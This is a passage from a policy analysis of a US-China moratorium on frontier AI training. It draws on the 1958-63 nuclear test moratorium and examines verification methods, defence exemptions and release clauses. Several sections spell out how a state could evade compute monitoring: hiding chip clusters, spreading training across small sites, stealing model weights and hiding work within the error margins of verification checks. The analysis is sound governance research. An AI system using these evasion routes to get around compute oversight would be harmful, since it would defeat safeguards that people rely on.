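When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed military AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise is broader, since a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break it but perhaps not the second. President Biden and Xi had made a more limited commitment in 2024, to keep the decision to use nuclear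 weapons under human control.

The Chinese account doesn't confirm Bessent's. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

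Even a precise version would govern only how armed forces use AI, so both countries could keep it while training models as fast as they liked. Bessent himself said it had nothing to do with competition. The week of the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes.

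The talks could still help a later pause survive. If American intelligence saw signs of a large Chinese training run, officials could use a working channel to ask about it before deciding whether to resume American training. This would be most useful in a stag hunt, where a false alarm can end cooperation that both sides want. It would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a cheating government would lie. The next chance to take the talks further is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects the two presidents to deal with tariffs.

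### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Rival powers have once before stopped testing their most important military technology without agreed inspection. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in the autumn of 1958, as they began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then all three stopped for almost three years. The Western governments wanted inspection teams to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded such visits largely as a cover for spying.

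At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing international tension and the French tests. It exploded a bomb two days later and dozens more that autumn, including the largest in history. Preparations for so many tests must have begun well before the announcement. The United States responded with an underground test on 15 September, but it wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April.

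In March 1962, President Kennedy told Americans that they knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also said the United States couldn't just stay ready to test, because its laboratories could not keep their best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place. In the formula for the repeated game, *k* should therefore include both the time the injured side needs to detect the violation and the time it needs to resume. AI developers might restart more quickly, since they would still have their chips and would be running and adapting existing models throughout a pause. A treaty that also banned research into better training methods, as MIRI's draft does, would take away part of that readiness.

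The nuclear testing moratorium lasted longer than a strict prisoner's dilemma would suggest. Each side could quickly detect the other's large tests with seismographs and air samples, and both already had enough weapons that a single series of tests would not decide a war. A pause in AI training would have neither advantage if developers could hide large runs and the resulting lead were decisive.

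In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. They left out underground tests because they still could not agree on inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued those tests for nearly three more decades.

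## Can restraint be verified when computing is secret?

AI training would be hard to detect from abroad, like the underground nuclear tests that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not ban. Training produces no fallout, and from outside, a data centre that is training a model looks much like one that is using a model to answer questions.

An inspector would have to find the large clusters of chips and establish whether they were training models or only running them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways a government could cheat. It could lie about what a declared cluster had done, openly do something forbidden and hope nobody noticed, run secret work on a declared cluster, or hide a whole cluster. It would choose the method that inspectors checked least well, so strong checks against one method don't make up for weak checks against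 another.

### Finding the chips

Production and sales records are the best starting point because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends following chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres.

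Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The buildings Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

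Smuggling and overseas rentals make chip sales records less reliable. Epoch AI counted alleged cases of diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, equal to a quarter of the compute that China had legally imported or made itself. Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and the count omits undetected smuggling. Chinese companies also openly rent chips abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips through a Japanese company. A sales record would show that company's name rather than Tencent's. Foreigners also can't track Huawei's chips from the factory without China's help.

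Researchers already use satellite images to find large data centres by their cooling equipment, as in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The method works down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. One automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. A state could also put a larger cluster underground or inside a factory.

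Electricity records help in a similar way, since a data centre draws steady power day and night, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for investigators to check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A foreign government would usually need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, and a secret site might have its own generators.

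On-site inspectors can count chips, look for hidden rooms and install cameras to check that nobody moves anything. This requires no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart argued that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. But inspectors can visit only places they know about or suspect, and the host may delay them at the gate. Counting chips also doesn't show what they are computing.

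### Telling training from inference

During pretraining, chips constantly send each other large updates to the model's parameters. During inference they mostly exchange text, which is far less data. Inspectors could therefore hinder pretraining while still allowing inference by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggested groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Engineers could probably do this by modifying existing equipment, and inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code.

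At MIRI's rate for H100s, one such group would take about 24 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat more than the estimated compute for OpenAI's GPT-5, but nine days to reach 10²³ FLOP, MIRI's ceiling for post-training. Connection limits therefore work much better for a moratorium on very large runs than for one that also restricts fine-tuning.

Developers could also learn to train with less communication. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes, already consists largely of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes for checking inference would probably be ineffective, because a developer could do much of this training on monitored machines. Its author later became more optimistic, expecting that engineers could develop some stricter checks at short notice.

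Inspectors can also check the operator's own account of its work. The operator declares which model it ran on which inputs, and the inspectors' computers rerun a random sample to see if the outputs match. The inspectors then compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in that time, which they estimate using power meters. Neither step is exact. Two honest runs can give slightly different outputs, so current prototypes tolerate a discrepancy of about 1%, and an operator could hide something within that margin. Power patterns alone can suggest whether a cluster is training a model, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to confirm it.

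The chips themselves could keep the records. A security feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could log every job and sign the log with a secret key. The delay in a chip's replies to computers at known locations could also show roughly where it is, since signals can't travel faster than light. Nvidia and other chipmakers already sell or plan chips with some of these features.

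A government could probably defeat the security features in current chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's related security technology, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its responses. New chips could be more secure, but Baker and colleagues estimated that replacing just four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Whistleblowers and spies

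People can expose almost any kind of cheating, including attempts to defeat the technical checks. Baker and colleagues recommend ordinary espionage, staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini named 1,254. If either project had been forbidden, any of those people might have reported it.

A secret military project would have fewer potential informants, because it would employ fewer people and choose them for their loyalty. As AI does more of the research, the project may need even fewer people. Whether an informant comes forward also depends on luck. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

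Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that states could probably get around technical methods of verification until researchers had made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, gave a more hopeful assessment that states could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both agree that the equipment still has to be developed and installed. A moratorium that began next month would therefore depend mainly on inspections, satellites and human sources, which governments could already use.

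### A classified data centre

Under a training moratorium, armed forces could keep running their models on large secret clusters. Inspectors who found 70,000 H100s in one of the Pentagon's planned 100-megawatt centres would therefore not have found a violation, even though those chips could take only hours to reach MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP limit for training a new model.

Suppose the inspectors could account for 95% of the centre's computing. The remaining 5%, equivalent to 3,500 chips, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three days but would need more than ten months to reach 10²⁶. That margin of error would be tolerable for a limit of 10²⁶, near today's frontier, but too large to enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

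Tighter monitoring would expose more of the agency's work. The last column of this table is the author's assessment.

| Method | Usable now? | What a secret data centre might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | For most chips | How many chips it has, and sometimes where |
| Satellite and power data | For large sites | Location, and surges in use before an operation |
| On-site inspection | If the host agrees | Layout, guards and vulnerable equipment |
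| Connection limits | After some engineering | How many chips work together |
| Repeating declared work | As prototypes | Models, questions and answers, unless well protected |
| Records kept by chips | Not reliably against a state | Everything the chips ran, if their security fails |
| Human sources | Yes | Whatever the source knows |

An agency could probably accept disclosing where its data centres are. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and satellites can already see the largest data centres. Details of the equipment are more sensitive. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a 2025 report claiming that a $20,000 attack on the right component could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. An inspector who walked past the cooling and power systems might learn which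 component to attack.

The questions an intelligence agency asks its models are even more sensitive. If the NSA had to show foreign inspectors what it asked Mythos, China could learn from the log which of its networks the agency had entered. China would then repair them, and might gain more from the inspection than from cheating.

### Why the transparency needed may be too dangerous

Verifying restraint without exposing secrets is an old problem in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If a weapon is surrounded by other secrets, there may be no level of monitoring that satisfies both conditions.

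In their model, one state might arm secretly while another watches. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes it if it doesn't succeed. Success would gain the cheat *G*, compared with being caught, and each attempt costs *c*. *S* is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race, and δ is the weight given to the next period, as in the repeated game. With these symbols, a necessary condition for the agreement to hold is

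δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *c*.

The left side is the most the cheat can lose, since either success or exposure ends the agreement. The right side is what it expects to gain. With illustrative values of δ = 0.95, *S* = 3, *G* = 8 and *c* = 0.2, if a secret effort has a 20% chance of success in each period, monitoring must have at least a 33% chance of exposing it. If the chance of success rises to 40%, that minimum rises to 99%. AI that speeds up AI research could make a secret project succeed sooner, and so require much closer monitoring.

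The danger of revealing secrets limits how much monitoring each side will accept. If deterring violations takes more monitoring than that, the two sides can't make an agreement, even though both would be better off with one. If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, some level of monitoring would always be enough.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had given up its banned weapons, because Saddam feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could count, but not their armies and air forces, because Britain feared that inspections would expose its weaknesses. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections when they banned intermediate-range missiles. They had dropped the idea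 of inspections anywhere at any time and had concluded that narrower ones would reveal little of military value.

The cases support the theory, but negotiations fail for several reasons at once, so it is hard to know how often secrecy was decisive. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change can also lead rivals to accept agreements, sometimes with intensive inspections.

AI chips are more like the armies than the warships, because they are numerous, have valuable civilian uses and, in an intelligence agency's data centre, process the secrets themselves. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore suggests that governments would accept inspections of commercial data centres more readily than of military ones. The nuclear agreement with Iran followed this pattern. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested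 explosives. A moratorium could exempt military sites in the same way, but a rival would then have to take the government's word about the clusters that worried it most.

### Inspecting without reading the data

Technology might ease this conflict by letting inspectors learn whether an agency had complied without seeing what it had done. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the inspecting country supplies and operates in a room that the host guards. The host feeds in records of its computing, the cluster reruns a sample of the computations, and only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the room. The host blocks radio signals and searches everyone who comes out.

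The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have done confidential checking on a small scale, using security features in chips to run safety tests without exposing everything to each other. But they were cooperating willingly, and no foreign intelligence service was trying to steal the data.

An agency using a trusted cluster would have to copy its secret models and questions onto machines built by its rival, where a single hidden transmitter could leak them. Inspectors would have to trust that the records were complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a method for recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world that doesn't require a processor both sides trust. Inspectors could compare this record with the agency's declarations, but they would still need a safe way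 to do so.

Even the amount of computing can be revealing. If an agency's use of its models tripled one weekend, a rival might guess that an operation was coming. Reporting the figures 60 days late would protect the operation, but it would also give a cheat up to 60 more days before anyone noticed.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could in principle remove the conflict by reporting only whether a state had complied. But the United States reportedly used United Nations inspections in Iraq for its own spying. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to distrust such inspectors, and American officials would worry that some of them were Chinese spies.

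Connection limits look more acceptable to an intelligence agency than any of these arrangements because inspectors could check the cables without examining the agency's work. An agency could also switch off chips it didn't need and let inspectors seal them. These measures could give a rival reasonable confidence that nobody was pretraining a frontier model at a known site. They couldn't rule out fine-tuning, so the strictest moratoriums would still require the kind of access that agencies are most likely to refuse.

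### How large could a hidden project be?

Inspectors would also have to worry about sites they didn't know existed. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceivably hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. Their rough upper bound is the million or so chips that nobody can trace. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic and estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

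*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests it would be hard to rule out a secret diversion of 5% of China's compute. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had legally obtained or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so 5% would be about 60,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls even the total an unanswered question.

The table treats every chip as an H100 and assumes that all of them work on one run at MIRI's rate.

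| Hidden chips | Basis | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Smallest site that satellites reliably find | 16 weeks | 3 years |
| 60,000 | 5% of China's legal and domestic supply | 19 days | 6 months |
| 100,000 | Top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range | 11 days | 16 weeks |
| 300,000 | 1.5% of the world's chips | 4 days | 5 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | Rough upper bound | 1 day | 11 days |

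A real project would take longer than these times, because it would also need chips for experiments and would run less efficiently in hiding. The times still show that inspectors could miss a project large enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-5. Training a model clearly better than the frozen frontier models would probably take more compute or better methods.

A state could also spread training over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a developer could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware in clusters too small to require registration under the treaty. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take $3.8 billion, and because the method is inefficient, the model would be about as good as one trained normally with a fifth as much computing. The largest published run of this kind used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so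 the estimates for bigger runs are uncertain.

Rahman works at MIRI, which has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses in its own treaty. He thinks limiting internet speeds and monitoring traffic would probably fail against a distributed network, but that chip registries, whistleblowers and surprise inspections could together expose it. Such a network can avoid detection by satellite, but only by relying on more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* points out that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician might talk.

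Better training methods would make small projects more dangerous. MIRI cited a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years, and satellites would probably miss the site. Rahman assumes that a treaty restricting research would slow the improvement to 50% a year, but the same model would then need only about 4,400 chips after two years, still too few for satellites to detect reliably. A moratorium that depended on satellites would therefore get harder to verify every year.

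A thief could skip pretraining by stealing a frontier model's parameters. Chip records and power meters wouldn't reveal the theft, and running the stolen model would look like permitted inference. To get ahead of the victim, the thief would have to train the model further, but 1,000 hidden H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling for post-training in about 27 hours. Guarding the parameters would do more to prevent this than searching for clusters.

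### The violator's head start

How much a cheat gains depends on how fast it trains and how long the other side takes to respond. Let *s* be its speed, in months of normal frontier progress per month, as in the calculation for a unilateral pause. If the other side needs *D* months to detect the violation and *R* months to restart its own training, the cheat's head start is

*s*(*D* + *R*).

| Violator's speed, *s* | Six months to detect, three to restart | One month to detect, one to restart |
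|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 1 month |
| 0.25 | 2.25 months | About two weeks |

If AI models kept improving at hacking at their recent pace, a cheat with a nine-month head start would have models that could handle hacking tasks almost four times as long as its rivals' models could. With a two-month head start, the tasks would be only about a third longer.

An existing lead would offset some of the damage. If the United States entered the moratorium six months ahead, it would still be slightly ahead after a Chinese head start of 4.5 months. But that lead would disappear if the rules let China train until it matched the frozen American models.

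Some verification methods would make *R* longer. If a treaty divided clusters into groups with slow connections between them, engineers would have to reconnect the groups before starting a large training run. This measure would best protect an intelligence agency's secrets, but it could add weeks or months to the time the agency's suppliers needed to restart.

The detection time *D* has to include the time leaders take to accept the evidence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is "loath to call out" violations and often keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If hesitation added six months to the slower case, a full-speed cheat would gain 15 months instead of nine. A government might also have a better reason to hesitate, because publishing its evidence could expose the spy or intercepted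 message that provided it.

Anyone who secretly breaks a moratorium usually has to choose between speed and secrecy. A project running at a tenth of normal speed might stay hidden for three years, but if rivals then needed three months to restart their own training, its head start would be only about four months of normal progress. A larger project would move faster but leave more traces. The exception is a government with a classified cluster that is publicly known but closed to inspectors. It could train there at full speed on chips it was openly allowed to own.

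## Which exemptions and safeguards could make a pause acceptable?

A full defence exemption would let governments train models inside their own classified clusters without violating the pause. Agencies would find this form of pause the easiest to accept, but it would also weaken the pause the most. Under narrower allowances, agencies would have to give up more. Negotiators could also offer hedges, such as keeping engineers ready to restart, which lower the risk of joining a pause without permitting any forbidden training.

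### A full defence exemption

AI laws often exempt the armed forces. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also excludes national defence.

Recital 24 of the AI Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the grounds that the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states. It also calls international law the better framework for military AI. Negotiators settled the exclusion only in the final stages of their talks, according to a post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law. The post warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover.

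The EU AI Act's military exclusion does limited harm to the Act, which mainly regulates how people sell and use AI. Its rules on hiring software still protect job applicants when an army uses an unregulated model for military purposes. A similar exemption would do more harm to a training moratorium, which is meant to stop anyone from making a more capable model. If the fear is that developers will lose control of such a model, the risk is much the same when a defence ministry orders it.

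If a moratorium used the EU's wording, a company could keep pretraining frontier models as long as it made them only for defence customers. Companies that had stopped commercial training would have spare chips and specialists, and the Pentagon already wants data centres big enough to train large models. Frontier training would then move into government programmes, where outside safety researchers would see much less of it.

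A pause that exempted military and intelligence programmes might still slow AI development. The Pentagon has far less to spend on AI infrastructure than private companies do, and a secret programme couldn't recover its costs by selling to the public. But governments could raise their spending quickly if they thought a rival was doing so.

If a moratorium exempted military and intelligence models, Chinese officials would probably see the United States withholding new chatbots from the public while training better models for its hackers and military planners. They would claim the same exemption, and a huge training run that inspectors found on a Chinese base would not violate the moratorium. Both countries would then be racing again, with less public scrutiny than before.

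MIRI's draft treaty contains no defence exemption in its articles on training, chips and research. Sensitive sites get lighter checks but the same compute limits. Scher and colleagues mention that another agreement might treat all AI data centres as military facilities, given the threat they could pose.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft without mentioning an exemption for military models.

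### Permission for small training runs

A moratorium could let agencies fine-tune their existing models below a compute limit, which would cover most of the maintenance those models need. Rivals would give up little by agreeing to this exemption, because a ban on training runs that need only 16 chips would restrict only the governments that chose to comply.

The limit has to apply to total training compute as well as to each run. MIRI's draft requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could finish in under three hours. An agency that trained all year on those chips in runs of that size could complete about 3,100 of them, for a total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 30 times what the draft allows for a new model.

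An annual cap of 10²³ FLOP on changes to any one model would close this gap and still allow ten large fine-tuning runs. But inspectors would have to add up a year of small jobs, including classified ones. China might accept the American total on trust, because an agency that doubled this allowance would still be far from a new frontier model.

### A shared exception for cyber defence

Some American legislators want to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI while exempting some defensive uses. *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, lists bans on using AI for nuclear weapons and on the general deployment of autonomous weapons. It also lists narrow exceptions for cybersecurity, the protection of troops and local defence such as missile interception.

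A moratorium could also let every party train models for cyber defence. This would address the agencies' most justified fear, that a rival's newer model will find flaws their own model missed.

Gillibrand's exceptions are for uses of AI, but an exception for training can't depend on use in the same way. The same model can serve both defence and attack, so Chinese officials would probably regard an American "defensive" model as a hacking tool.

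If both countries received each exempted model at the same time, neither would gain a lead from it. But both countries' hackers would also have it, and they can often exploit a flaw faster than engineers can repair it everywhere. A safer arrangement would be to keep the model at a joint facility, use it to find flaws in software that both countries rely on, such as the Linux operating system, and release only the repairs. Even a published repair can show an attacker where the flaw was, so slow organisations would remain exposed until they installed it.

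The NSA would get less from this arrangement than it wants, because it couldn't use the model on its own secret networks or on foreign ones. It could still use its existing models on both.

MIRI's draft could allow the joint facility as one of its exceptions for safe activities, but either government would probably veto the facility if it suspected the other wanted the model more for attack than for defense.

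### Training at jointly monitored sites

Governments could confine frontier training to a few sites with inspectors from both countries. MIRI's draft requires both countries' inspectors to approve medium-sized runs. It also restricts developers to an approved list of methods for these runs and lets the technical body halt training if the model shows worrying abilities. A joint site would apply similar rules to larger runs.

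A shared training site would give agencies new general-purpose models without revealing their secrets. The site would train on unclassified data, and each agency would receive a copy and adapt it with small training runs that the moratorium permits. The agencies wouldn't gain an advantage over the rival, because it would receive the same model on the same day. A defence ministry that mainly feared falling behind might accept this, but one with orders to achieve "overmatch", meaning clear military superiority, could not.

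A rival could trust a joint site more than any other arrangement that allows frontier training, because its own inspectors would be watching. The United States might object to such a site because Chinese inspectors would learn American training methods. A thief from a third country would also need to break into only one place to steal the world's best model.

Joint training poses a difficulty for supporters of a pause because AI capability would keep growing, though either government could stop it. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project and years of success in alignment research among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose. In their plan, joint training would follow a halt, not replace it.

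### Slower growth instead of a halt

The SAFE AI Act draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to tackle the pace of AI development directly. They think it would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research.

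Limits on inputs such as compute would be easier to enforce than limits on capability. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Input limits, however, have to account for improvements in training methods. If the rules let the largest training run double each year and methods improve threefold in the same time, the effect is the same as a sixfold annual increase in compute.

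Agencies would still get new models, only later, and the Pentagon's 30-day rule would still have something to deliver. But the bill would slow only developers under American jurisdiction. If those developers move at a fraction *g* of their usual speed for *T* months, an American lead of *L* months becomes

*L* + (*g* − *s*)*T*,

where *s* is China's speed as before. For a six-month lead and a period of 18 months, this gives:

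| China's speed, *s* | American halt (*g* = 0) | American half speed (*g* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 months behind | 6 months ahead |
| 1 | 12 months behind | 3 months behind |
| 1.2 | 15.6 months behind | 6.6 months behind |

At half speed, the United States would keep some of its lead for 18 months as long as *s* averaged less than about 0.83. Under a complete halt, *s* would have to average less than a third. A unilateral slowdown is therefore much easier for defence planners to accept than a unilateral halt, but safety researchers would gain only nine months over that period instead of 18.

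They might have to wait even for that, because most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to stop dangerous models almost immediately.

### The military's price in 1963

*JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August 1963, sets out the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's terms for the treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests. The Chiefs wanted to be sure that the Soviet Union had no important lead that the treaty would make permanent, that successful cheating wouldn't seriously change the military balance, and that the United States could withdraw without delay. If the treaty fell short on either of the first two points, it had to bring compensating advantages.

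The treaty fell short because the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful bombs, and the United States couldn't catch up without testing in the atmosphere. The Chiefs accepted this because they had never considered such bombs important and American forces were stronger overall. They also hoped the treaty would divide the Soviet Union from China. They still asked for four safeguards, which President Kennedy confirmed to Senate leaders in September.

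The last two columns of this table are the author's comparison with AI.

| Safeguard in 1963 | Counterpart in an AI pause | Effect on the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive underground testing | Extensive training below the limit | Capability keeps growing |
| Modern laboratories that keep their scientists | Training teams that stay together | Little, if they do other work |
| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly | Chips and plans ready for a large run | Either side can leave quickly |
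| Better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese activity | More intelligence on foreign AI | Cheating becomes riskier |

Of the safeguards attached to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, continued underground testing most undermined the goal of ending the arms race. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. If agencies insisted on an equally generous allowance for post-training, a moratorium could lose most of its effect.

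That safeguard later became less demanding. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (2020) describes how stockpile stewardship, the upkeep of existing weapons, became an alternative to underground testing. Light fine-tuning of frozen models would be the nearest equivalent. But the United States made this change after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so it is weak evidence that agencies would accept only light fine-tuning during a race with China.

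The Chiefs also judged that secret Soviet tests would make little difference to the overall balance, but American cyber agencies could not easily conclude that a secret training run would matter so little.

### Release if a rival is caught

The nuclear test ban let each country leave on 90 days' notice, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff found this satisfactory. The same notice period might be too long for AI, because a rival training at full speed would gain another three months before the notice expired. A release clause would lift the limits as soon as a rival was caught breaking them.

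The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a clause of this kind. United Nations sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025.

Under MIRI's draft, the governing council acts by consensus, so China could block a joint finding that China had cheated. The draft therefore leaves the United States and China to check on each other in parallel, and it provides for dispute resolution to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions". Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a violator's AI project.

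The draft also tries to make withdrawal less advantageous. The council may cap annual chip production so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave. Any transfer of chipmaking equipment requires consensus, and the decision depends partly on the risk that the recipient will withdraw. A country that withdrew in response to a violation would face the same chip shortage as one that withdrew to race ahead.

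The SAFE AI Act would be an ordinary American law, so the government would have to loosen or repeal its limits to abandon them. Published accounts mention no provision tying the limits to China's behaviour. Congress could add a clause suspending them if the president certified that a rival had trained a model above a stated size. Defence officials would probably like this, but a president who disliked the limits could make that certification on thin evidence.

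False alarms could end a pause even if leaders are honest. Suppose that evidence wrongly suggests a violation in 2% of months. A pause that ended automatically at the first false alarm would have a 48% chance of lasting three years (0.98³⁶). If the clause required two independent sources, each with that error rate, to indicate a violation in the same month, the chance would rise to almost 99%.

The stricter rule would also miss more real violations. If each source independently has a 50% chance of noticing a violation in any month, a single source would take two months on average to notice it, but it would take four months on average for both to notice it in the same month. A rival would still be more likely to accept the stricter rule, because the rival would worry less that Washington was looking for an excuse.

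A release could also be partial. If inspectors found that China had trained a model with three times the permitted compute, the United States could gain the right to do the same, while the other limits stayed in force. This would give agencies a remedy without letting a small violation end the whole agreement.

### Teams and chips ready to restart

After the 1958 halt in nuclear testing, the United States dismantled most of the complex infrastructure at its test sites. The introduction to William Ogle's history of the period describes the return to testing as "technically agonizing" and very expensive.

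To avoid repeating this with AI, a defence ministry could pay developers to keep their training teams together, maintain the software for large runs and reserve enough connected chips. During the pause, the engineers could work on safety, small permitted runs and scaffolding. Readiness would still be hard to maintain for decades. In 1993 American policy called for the ability to test a nuclear weapon within two to three years, and ten years later Congress was demanding the ability to test within 18 months.

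The main objection is that a country that can restart training quickly can also abandon the pause quickly, leaving others little time to react. If both sides stay ready to restart, each has to worry that the other will have a new model within months of leaving the pause.

Suppose a frontier training run takes three months and, when one country withdraws from the pause, the other starts preparing immediately. The table compares two levels of readiness, each applied to both countries.

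| What the rival does | Restart takes 1 month | Restart takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws, then prepares | New model after 4 months, no head start | New model after 15 months, no head start |
| Prepares in secret, then withdraws | New model after 3 months, 1-month head start | New model after 3 months, 12-month head start |

Low readiness gives diplomats another 11 months to save the agreement if the rival withdraws without having prepared in secret. If the rival has prepared, the side that kept its readiness low is a year behind. Reducing readiness is therefore wise only if inspectors can detect preparations as well as training. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, had the same concern about the test ban. According to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, he would have accepted a freeze in weapons technology but saw no clear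 way to stop the Soviet Union from preparing new tests.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if chips remain in existence, a country may be able to break out of the moratorium too quickly. If countries got rid of their AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips so that people can go on using existing models. Agencies also want to keep using these models, but the chips that run a frozen model for the NSA could also help train its successor. A moratorium that leaves models in use therefore preserves much of the ability to resume training, whatever else the parties agree.

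One compromise would keep the teams together but limit the connections between chips. Reconnecting the chips would take both countries time, and inspectors on site could see much of that work.

### Better intelligence and faster adoption

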